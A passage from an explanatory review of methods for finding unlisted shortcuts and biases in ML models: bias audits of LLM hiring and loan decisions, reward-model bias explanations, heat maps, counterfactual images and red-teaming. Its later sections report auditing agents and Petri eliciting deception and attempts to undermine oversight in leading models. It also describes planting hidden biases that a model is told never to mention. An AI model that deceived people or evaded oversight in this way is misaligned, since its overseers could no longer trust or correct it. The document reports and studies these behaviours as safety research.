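Thirty inputs chosen at random would include a feature present in 5% of inputs about 79% of the time, and a feature present in 1% only about 26% of the time. The clusters make the sample more varied, and a language model can suggest concepts that are not in the examples. But it could easily fail to suggest a feature that is both rare and unfamiliar.

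### Testing whether the flips are due to chance

Suppose a lender's model judges 200 loan applications, each written once in formal English and once in casual English.

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 120 | 16 |
| Formal version rejected | 4 | 60 |

Formal writing raises the approval rate by (16 − 4) / 200, or 6 percentage points. The program uses McNemar's test to decide whether this could be luck. The test ignores the 180 applications that got the same decision twice and looks only at the 20 that flipped. If tone made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 is then

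2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 heads in 20 tosses, and the 2 accounts for getting that many tails instead.

A split of 16 to 4 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if tone were the only concept tested. But if the program tested 100 concepts that had no effect, about five would pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.0005, and a split of 16 to 4 fails. A split of 18 to 2 would pass, and so would the original proportions in twice as many applications (32 to 8), where the probability is about 0.0002. The program starts with about 200 inputs, doubles the number at each stage, and stops early when the answer is clear or a concept has almost no chance of passing. It sets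 an even stricter threshold for the early stages.

A longer list of concepts makes small effects harder to detect. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which flip, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 points. If the list contains 50 concepts, the threshold falls to 0.001, and an effect must be about 4.6 points to be detected as often. Auditors who add concepts to improve coverage need more inputs to keep the test equally sensitive.

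### What the program found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table combines concepts that describe the same feature in different words. The last column gives the range of increases in the acceptance rate.

| Feature that raised acceptance | Task | Models affected | Increase (percentage points) |
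|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Female applicant | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Female applicant | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Black applicant, or a name that suggests one | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Minority ethnicity or religion | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Minority ethnicity | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Spanish ability | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
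| Formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

An earlier team had chosen gender and race by hand as features to test and found that both had effects in hiring. The program found the same effects without being given a list. Arcuschin and colleagues present the effects of Spanish, English and tone as new discoveries, but these make up only six of the 52 effects they report. The other 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which any expert on discrimination would have listed.

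The six features are also new only in the sense that there was no human list for loans to compare with the program's, because the earlier team had studied hiring. A loan officer asked to write one might well have included poor English. The study shows that software can produce a sensible list with little effort, but not that the list contains features experts would miss.

The effects are probably real, even though about a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero. Those intervals treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples, while McNemar's test uses the pairing and is more sensitive. The reason for an effect can be less clear. In a follow-up with 200 résumés per language, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, not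 just language skills. However, the follow-up left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the program had originally found the Spanish effect, and none of the language effects passed the corrected threshold.

One run of the program can also miss effects that another finds. In five runs on loans with the same model, it found an effect of gender in all five, of English and formal tone in four, and of minority ethnicity in only two. Repeating the search is therefore worthwhile, even with the same software.

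### Concepts that the program names but does not report

After removing duplicates, the program had 556 concepts for the three tasks. It dropped 235, or 42%, because the edits changed too much else. The hiring task had by far the highest share dropped, at 167 of 257.

Age was one of the dropped concepts. To make an applicant look older, the language model added jobs going back twenty years, which also gave the applicant more experience. None of the pairs the program checked isolated age, so it never tested the concept in that form. An employer would want to know whether a model discriminates by age, and a person could probably have written a better edit by adding a date of birth. Auditors should therefore read the list of dropped concepts and write their own edits for the important ones.

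Some of the edits that passed are imperfect too. In the published example for formal tone, the formal applicant wants a holiday for "my family and me", while the casual applicant wants to relax and have "some great times". The model approved the first loan and rejected the second, but mentioning a family may have helped the formal applicant. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and for 80% of them the ratings were within one point of the software's on a five-point scale.

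The program also leaves out features that the tested model's responses give as reasons, and these can have the largest effects. In one follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the program dropped it because 79% of the responses cited it. In another test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the program dropped that as well. This suits Arcuschin and colleagues' purpose, which was to find what a person would miss by reading the model's reasoning. But a model can also rely on a spurious feature that its reasoning mentions, so an auditor looking for shortcuts should keep these results and ask experts whether each feature ought to count.

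A report of no effects could be misleading. For university admissions, the program reported no effects for Grok 4.1 Fast, but it had already dropped 87% of the concepts because the model mentioned them so often. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist.

### Why the planted biases do not measure coverage

To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model through its instructions. For example, they could tell the model to approve women, reject men and never mention gender. They used 20 concepts, each in both directions, and the program detected 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%). In another 40 cases, they told the model to state the bias openly, and the program correctly reported none of them.

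The 85% measures how well the program detects a bias once the right concept is on its list. The researchers drew all 20 concepts from those the program had already suggested for the loan task, so the test could not include a bias that the language model had not suggested. The result therefore doesn't show how often the program would suggest the right concept in an ordinary audit, or what share of hidden biases it would find.

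The test was fairly easy, even as a measure of detection. The model had instructions to always approve one group and always reject the other, whereas the natural effects changed acceptance by only a few points. The program missed six biases because it wrongly classified the concept as one of the model's stated reasons.

To test coverage, someone who had not seen the program's suggestions would need to choose the planted biases. Some should be unusual, such as a preference for applications that mention a particular day of the week, because familiar ones would mostly test whether the language model can suggest biases that people already worry about.

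### Starting from patterns in the training data

A program can also look for features that predict the answer in the training data, then test which of them a model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests patterns in the text. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that checks whether an example contains it. One line checks for a negation in a sentence, such as "never" or "not".

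The code lets UNMASK count how often each pattern occurs with each label. It looks for associations in one part of the data, checks them in another, and keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns. Language models then rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than 3 percentage points, UNMASK flags the classifier as relying on the pattern.

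On natural language inference, the task Joshi and He used to study incomplete edits, the program reduced 625 suggestions to 172 distinct patterns and then to ten. These included known shortcuts, such as predicting entailment when two sentences share many words. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten. RoBERTa, which had learned from the same data, relied on six and did not appear to use the other three that BERT relied on.

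However, a model that fails the test for a pattern may still rely on it. The pattern most strongly associated with a label was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, which made the odds of a contradiction ten times higher. Neither model passed the test for reliance on this pattern, yet removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT did rely on. Only 1% of contradictions contained the pattern, so the test may have had too few examples to be reliable.

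The results on toxic online comments allow a rough comparison with a human list. People had annotated the comments for eight identity groups, and six of the program's ten patterns contained words for groups on that list. Together, these six covered all the groups except "male" and "female". Three of the other patterns, which were insults, interjections and frequent use of "you", were unrelated to the list. A simpler method that picked the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the eight groups.

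All ten patterns affected both models, and insults affected them most. It is debatable whether an insult is a spurious feature of a toxic comment, since calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic. The program cannot settle this, so experts need to review the patterns it finds before anyone trains a model to ignore them.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain BERT and measured accuracy on the group where it did worst. Accuracy was 71.8% with UNMASK's patterns and 65.1% with a language model's suggestions without the statistical checks. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with human group labels. Checking the suggestions against data therefore seems to help, and the final list worked about as well as the human labels. The advantage depended on the retraining method, though. With another method, patterns from the simpler word-counting approach gave 69.3%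 and UNMASK's gave 66.0%.

UNMASK bases its suggestions on 5,000 examples, compared with 30 for Arcuschin and colleagues' program. But it can only suggest features that a line of code can check in the text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on topic, meaning or style. Formal tone, one of the features Arcuschin and colleagues found, would probably be hard to capture this way.

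### Starting from the model's own scores

Neither program uses the tested model's behaviour to suggest features. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from that behaviour. They study reward models, training a smaller language model to explain why one answer scores higher than another. This explainer is given a question and two answers, along with which answer scored higher, and suggests what about that answer might have raised its score.

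Software tests each suggestion with two edits. If the explainer suggests that the reward model gives friendlier answers higher scores, the software makes the lower-scoring answer friendlier, which should raise its score. It also makes the higher-scoring answer less friendly, which should lower its score. He and colleagues then trained the explainer to make the kinds of suggestion that pass both tests more often. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models.

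| Source of the suggestions | Suggestions that passed both tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, without a list | 35–38% |
| Explainer, before training on the test results | 25–40% |
| Explainer, after training on the test results | 38–48% |

GPT-4o did much better when it could describe a feature in its own words than when it had to choose from a human-written list, perhaps partly because the list's broad attributes are harder to match to a particular pair of answers. Training on the test results helped further, but more than half of the suggestions still failed at least one test. A convincing-sounding explanation of a model's score is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it with an edit.

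He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases in one reward model. The model seemed to favour padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertiveness and precise statements of uncertainty. They describe the method as free of predefined categories, but some of its training data came from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, whose edits target known biases. The explainer may therefore have learned what a bias looks like partly from human lists.

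*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five other reward models for biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy, and also found that reward models could respond to the order of answers and to the writing style of particular language models. Of the software's six features, padding and assertiveness clearly overlap with that list, but adding related topics does not. The software's list omits answer order and the style of particular models. The explainer looks only for behaviours that distinguish two answers, so it may have been unable to detect an effect of answer order. Some of the differences between the lists may also come from the different reward models used in the two studies.

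### Whether people and language models miss the same features

Software cannot test a concept that neither people nor a language model has proposed. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding experts' ideas to the list of concepts to test, which their program allows. How much this would help depends on whether experts and language models overlook different things. None of these studies measured that, because none compared the software's list with one that experts wrote for the same model.

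The overlap is likely to be large. Language models learn from what people have written, so they are probably best at naming features that people have already discussed. A language model might well suggest a hospital's marker as a shortcut today, because researchers have written about it since 2018, but it might not have done so before then. Arcuschin and colleagues' instructions strengthen this tendency by asking for concepts that might influence a "malicious or biased human", whereas a neural network may use features that even a biased human would not.

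The evidence from UNMASK points the same way but is hard to interpret. The software recovered most of the human list of identity groups and added three patterns. But the published list contains only the ten patterns that survived the statistical checks and scored best. The language model may have suggested words for men and women that the program then dropped because they predicted toxicity less well, so a group's absence from the list does not mean the language model failed to think of it.

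People and software have different information. A language model can read thousands of examples and suggest hundreds of concepts. A hospital technician knows that the emergency department uses a different scanner, even if nothing in the images or their records mentions it. Asking both is therefore likely to identify features that asking only one would miss, though both may be unable to name a trace that a scanner leaves in an image.

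In a direct test, an outsider would choose 20 shortcuts to plant, and experts and software would separately list the features they suspect. The shortcuts would need to be of many kinds, because a result for gender and tone would be weak evidence about scanner artefacts.

Auditors who consult both experts and software should ask the experts to write their list before they see the software's. The students and mechanics in the car experiment hardly noticed what was missing from the diagram they were shown, and experts could similarly overlook what is missing from a long, tidy list written by a language model.

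Asking several language models for suggestions would cost very little. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, suggesting concepts for all three tasks cost $1.19 of the $5,043 total. Most of the money went on running the edited inputs through the seven models, so an audit with a small budget may have to test fewer of the suggested concepts. If experts choose which to cut, they should keep some that seem implausible to them, because they would have been least likely to test those on their own.

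## Showing experts what the model relies on

Experts can also look for unlisted shortcuts in displays of what a model responds to, but they can reject a feature such as the hospital's marker only if the display makes them notice it.

### Heat maps, concept scores, influential examples and counterfactuals

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influence the model's output. The simplest kind shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for a class.

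A *concept score* measures how sensitive a model is to a property that somebody has named, so auditors can test the hospital's marker only if they think of it. They collect images that show the marker and images that do not, then find the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two sets. The score measures whether moving an image's activity in that direction makes the model more likely to answer "pneumonia".

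*Influential examples* are the training images that most affected the model's output for a particular test image. Software estimates how the error on the test image would change if a given training image had more weight in training. If the test image and all its most influential training images show a marker, the model may be relying on the marker.

A *counterfactual image* is a copy of an image that software has altered until the model changes its answer. The viewer compares the copy with the original to find the difference. The software searches for whatever changes the output, rather than making edits that an expert has chosen.

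### Viewers who do not know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the first three displays on models with planted shortcuts. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by age, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

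To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the artifact if it then reassigned more than 85% of those images to the class associated with the artifact. They called a network normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever artifact they added.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the ranges for four kinds of heat map on the hand X-rays:

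| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of an image with the artifact, against a perfect map of the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut model's map against normal model's map, images without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut model's map against normal model's map, images with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the heat maps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even when it was in the image. The second row represents the case of an auditor who has only images without the artifact. High similarity there means the shortcut model's maps would look normal to that auditor.

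Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such an auditor to the tag. This is probably right, because an auditor would have had trouble inferring a hospital tag from maps of images that did not contain one. But the figures are weaker evidence for the conclusion than the paper suggests. For three of the four kinds of map the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ, and it is unclear how much the maps of two normal models would have differed.

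Heat maps often highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. On dog photographs, the simplest kind of map scored 0.76 for its match with a perfect map of the tag in normal models and 0.71 in shortcut models. A bright patch over a marker is a good reason to edit the marker and see whether the output changes, but it does not show that the model relies on the marker.

Concept scores did not raise false alarms in these tests. They revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When the researchers scored only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for the shortcut and normal models did not differ significantly. A program that proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and failed on the stripes and the blur. Influential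 examples could reveal the artifact only if the auditor started from a test image that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

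| Display | No warning: normal model | No warning: shortcut model | Warning: normal model | Warning: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. But groups that saw heat maps or concept scores rated it a point lower than the normal model, which suggests that these explanations made some people suspicious. Influential examples seem to have lowered trust in both models. Only the group that received a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. The medians are rather noisy, since people who were warned but saw only predictions rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one.

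The ratings also measure recognition only indirectly, because someone can distrust a model without having noticed the artifact. The participants were not experts judging images from their own field. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, but no later controlled study appears to have measured how often domain experts find a planted shortcut they weren't told about.

### Information that people cannot see

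Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that displays may contain useful information that Adebayo's measures fail to detect. To show that the measures were weak, they scored heat maps made of pure noise. On a simple task with a striped artifact, the noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the heat-map table and ideal maps scored 1.000, so an auditor could not tell from the noise's score that the maps were worthless.

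They instead trained a program to tell from a display whether a model relies on a shortcut. For each artifact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it, all on images of simple shapes. They trained the program on displays from 70 models of each kind, then measured how often it was right about the other 60, where guessing would score 50%.

Even on images without the artifact, the program was right 84% to 90% of the time using heat maps and 88% to 94% using influential examples, when the images came from the class paired with the artifact in training. These ranges include results for an artifact made of noise spread over the whole image, the closest match to Adebayo's blur. With heat maps from other classes, the program was right only 59% to 69% of the time. Concept-based displays did worse than influential examples on both kinds of image.

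Cardozo and colleagues are therefore probably right that the displays contain more information than people get from them, "in ways often imperceptible to human users". However, the program had learned from 140 models with known answers, an advantage an auditor lacks. The researchers also trained a separate program for each artifact, so the scores do not show that a program could detect an artifact it was not trained on. A hospital group could look for markers this way by planting them in its own models, but it would have to think of the markers first.

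### What dermatologists recognised

Counterfactual images make the feature easier to notice, because the viewer only has to look for the difference between two otherwise similar pictures. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps.

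For each classifier, the team trained software to turn a photograph of a lesion into two versions, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing two altered images is safer than comparing an altered image with the original, because any trace the software always leaves should appear in both. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, looked at the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the team turned the descriptions into a list for the dermatologists to choose from, which they could still add to.

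Dermatologists use many of these differences themselves. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always came with a malignant prediction. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns or to the number of colours in the lesion.

Other differences were in the skin around the lesion, including hair, grooves, brown spots and pinkness. The team found no dermatological literature that treats these as common signs of melanoma. The dermatologists reported a difference in pinkness in 42% of one classifier's pairs of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The tint often covered the whole image, which suggests a change in lighting or camera settings. In ordinary clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently came with malignant predictions.

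DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness by using a program to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. A pinker tint made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The team could not check most other attributes this way because no reliable tool could change only the pigment pattern, for example.

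In the University of Washington Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the team, says heat maps are a poor fit for dermatology because the relevant attributes can overlap and appear as different textures and tones. A map that highlights the lesion does not show whether its colour, its pattern or both matter.

This is the best evidence that experts can recognise features they might not have listed, but it does not measure how often they do. Nobody asked the dermatologists beforehand what they expected the classifiers to use, and a careful dermatologist might well have listed lighting. The classifiers also had no planted shortcuts, so we don't know how many features both dermatologists missed. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could have obscured patterns peculiar to AI, and that features rare in the images, such as patches, had little chance of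 appearing.

### Retraining on the experts' answers

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation*, in which a teacher checks whether software has really changed an image's class, uses the same kind of recognition to repair a model. Bender and colleagues, who extended a 2023 version, make an altered copy of every training image. If the teacher judges that a copy's class hasn't really changed, they add the copy to the training data with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process for a set number of rounds.

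Suppose the classifier classifies a patient as healthy, and the software changes the prediction to pneumonia by adding the hospital's marker to the image. The radiologist sees that the lungs have not changed, so the edited image goes into the training data labeled healthy. With enough such images, the marker stops predicting pneumonia.

Choosing the best round is difficult because the validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model, may contain the same shortcut as the training data. Bender and colleagues instead choose using the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This share should be high if a classifier changes its prediction only when the disease changes.

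They compared the method with four others that used *group labels*, annotations that give each example's value for a known spurious feature. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, across four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. For each dataset, it includes only the best of the four other methods.

| Task | Spurious feature | Before repair | Best method with group labels | Counterfactual distillation |
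|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or serious face | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation performed best on four of the five datasets. Its lead was large on the squares and the smiles but only 1.6 points on hair colour. It also worked on the squares and the smiles when the spurious feature agreed with the label in every training image. The two group-label methods in that comparison could not run in this case, because they need some images where the two disagree.

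Bender and colleagues say that their method was at a disadvantage because the methods they compared it with had perfect group labels. But most of the experiments used a simulated teacher, a second network trained on a larger dataset without the spurious correlation. Somebody had to know about the shortcut to build that dataset, and a hospital with such a dataset could use the second network directly. The simulated teacher may also have passed on other knowledge from its additional data, which could explain why the method still improved accuracy when the training data contained no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute that gain to removing other, unknown spurious features.

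They tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation and one round of retraining. The human's answers clearly improved the classifier, though less than the simulated teacher's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit did not come from the extra images alone. But almost anyone can see whether a square or its background has changed brightness, so this result is weak evidence of how well pathologists would do with tissue.

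In a later comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) also found the method the most consistently effective of those they tested, but both had helped to develop it. They also tried to get group labels for the other methods by sorting heat maps into clusters and labelling each cluster. This worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small, which is when auditors most need help.

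### When the altered images mislead

Experts can recognise only the features that the software changes, and those changes may reflect the software's own biases. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a generator that added dark patches to some women's chins when it made their faces look older. In its training photographs, older men were more likely to have beards. An expert who saw the generated images might conclude that the classifier used facial hair to judge women's ages, even though the patches came from the generator.

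The software may also fail to find the shortcut. When Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with an older one called ACE, accuracy on smiles rose from 51.4% to 79.4%, almost as much as with their own. But ACE brought no improvement on the squares or the cancer images, so a generator that works on one task may not help on another. Two other generators made the cancer classifier worse than it was before the repair.

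Changing several features at once causes a different problem. Suppose the software makes an X-ray look like pneumonia by clouding the lung and adding the marker. The radiologist correctly says that the disease has changed, but this answer gives no reason to doubt the marker. Comparing several altered versions of each image helps if the alterations vary from one version to the next.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to avoid this by changing one learned feature at a time. Their program ranks the 6,144 visual features in a ready-made dictionary by how often changing each one changes the classifier's answer. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the features near the top included graffiti, which others had already reported as spurious, and railway tracks, which the researchers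 describe as a new find. Retraining the classifier to rely less on the tracks raised its average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The example also shows why experts should look at the images as well as the feature names. The software labelled two features "bin" and "travelling", but changing them altered the body of the railway car, which is proper evidence. The feature it labelled "tracks" was specifically a central view down a track running into the distance. An expert who read only the labels could have rejected good evidence and misunderstood the shortcut.

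### When experts approve a shortcut

Some spurious features have a plausible connection to the diagnosis. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate age or sun exposure, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. Hair and skin grooves can show where on the body a lesion is. DeGrave and colleagues call the medical relevance of such features debatable, and dermatologists could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier should use them.

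The follicle images show how this could go wrong during repair. Growing follicles are usually larger than those at the earlier, primordial stage, but the stage depends on how the surrounding cells are arranged. Of the 1,507 follicles in the dataset, 272 break the size pattern by being large and primordial or small and growing. A hurried expert who saw a follicle become larger might accept that its stage had changed. The image would then not help correct the model's reliance on size, and adding it to the training data with the new label would strengthen that reliance. The share of accepted images would also rise, so the mistake would look like progress.

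A model that seems to reason like an expert is not necessarily accurate, either. In the skin audit, the smartphone app Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but some other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma.

Experts may find it easier to reject a plausible shortcut if auditors ask "Would this difference still indicate melanoma in another clinic, with another camera?" rather than "Is this relevant?". The narrower question is harder to answer with a vague yes. None of these studies compared wordings, so this is only a suggestion.

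### The cost in expert time

The dermatologists took about 30 minutes to describe 20 pairs. Each of them judged 192 pairs for each of five classifiers. At that rate, the 960 pairs took each person about 24 hours, not counting the time they spent screening out images with visible flaws. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

Deciding whether an image's class has changed should be quicker than describing every difference. Counterfactual distillation with 1,000 training images needs up to 1,000 decisions in each round. That many would take 25 hours at the dermatologists' pace, but less than three at ten seconds per decision. Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical for experiments that need feedback on thousands of images, which is one reason they mostly simulated the teachers.

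With the 2026 method, experts make one decision per feature instead of one per image. An expert could review the 20 highest-ranked features in a few minutes, or spend longer on each and ask a colleague to check. But each decision affects many training images, so a wrong answer about a feature like follicle size would do much more damage than a wrong answer about one image.

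## Red-teaming as a search for unlisted failures

Experts who review a display of what a model relies on can judge only what the display contains. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs on which a model fails. Somebody still has to define a failure, but the searcher has no list to follow, may use any input, and earns a reward for each failure found. The hospital group could, for example, pay technicians for every healthy patient's X-ray that the classifier calls pneumonia. A technician might succeed with images from the portable scanner without knowing that the scanner matters.

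### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine*, an early experiment of this kind, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One classifier looked for hate speech and another for adult content, so that advertisers could avoid both. Random checks work badly for such rare material. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, a reviewer must read about 20,000 pages to find one that it missed, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms.

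The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers submitted web addresses and had no way to tell how well they were doing until human judges responded, which took up to a few hours. When the researchers showed them the classifier's output immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages it had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also cheated by disputing correct classifications. The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid larger bonuses for errors the classifier made with more confidence, up to 50 cents at full confidence.

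For comparison, students checked a random sample of pages, spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors in the random sample | Errors among the players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages overstate the players' success, because players saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page and could discard their failed attempts. The kind of error they found is more informative. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the random sample were close calls.

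The errors the players found also had something in common, since a new classifier trained on some of them did fairly well on the rest. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those showed the reverse, so the two methods had found different weaknesses. But a classifier can learn a pattern that nobody has put into words, so the owners could not tell from this result which features their model had got wrong.

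Later projects used the same incentive. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers mislabelled.

### Letting programs search

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) helped establish automated red-teaming. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The search found tens of thousands of them. It also identified groups of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others on average, a pattern that a person reading a few conversations could easily miss.

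*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more directed search. Its program, SURF, looks for behaviour that is fine in one context and wrong in another, such as contradicting a user.

1. The auditors describe the failure they want to find.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The list came from the prompts in a public training dataset.
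3. Another language model scores the tested model's response from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their attributes more often in the next round.

SURF found odd failures in leading models of late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 responded to a casual list of plans for different kinds of weather by writing a computer program. In nine of the searches, the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. The failures generally recurred in tens of per cent of the responses.

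A search can also combine software with human judgement. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes software that learns simple rules to approximate a model's confident predictions, then challenges workers with one rule at a time. For the pneumonia classifier, a rule might be that an image with a marker in the corner means pneumonia. To reject this rule, a radiologist would only need to recognize that it was wrong, if the software could express the rule in terms of the marker.

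### What auditing agents have found

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model over many turns and follows up on suspicious answers. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one that held hundreds of conversations in parallel to test Claude 4 before release. In a trial, it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of planted behaviours for such trials.

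Anthropic also says the agent found behaviour that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state in which Claude's conversations drifted towards gratitude and mystical themes. Few experts would have put that on a checklist. However, no human team searched the same model under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether people would have missed it.

Other findings involved less surprising kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports testing 14 leading models with an agent that started from 111 written instructions about what to explore. The agent elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, all of which AI safety researchers had worried about for years. Its contribution was to find particular situations in which these behaviours occur.

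People still have to read much of what an agent produces. When Anthropic used an agent to test OpenAI's models in 2025, the agent generated thousands of simulated interactions. Researchers reviewed these through machine-written summaries and their own reading, and Anthropic called this review the most labour-intensive part of the assessment.

### Counting kinds of failure

Most comparisons between human and automated red-teaming use the success rate, which is a poor measure of coverage because a searcher who succeeds 1,000 times in the same way has found only one kind of failure. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges and reports that automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users chose to automate, and they may have been more skilled than the others. The figures also don't show which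 group found more kinds of weakness.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how many distinct types of failure manual and automated red-teaming find in the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls manual red-teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack. This is plausible, but how much people contribute remains unknown.

The most successful automated searcher need not be the most varied. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested language models on a piece of software with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs, though different paths can lead to the same weakness.

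*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) counted verified attacks by type in a test of an AI agent:

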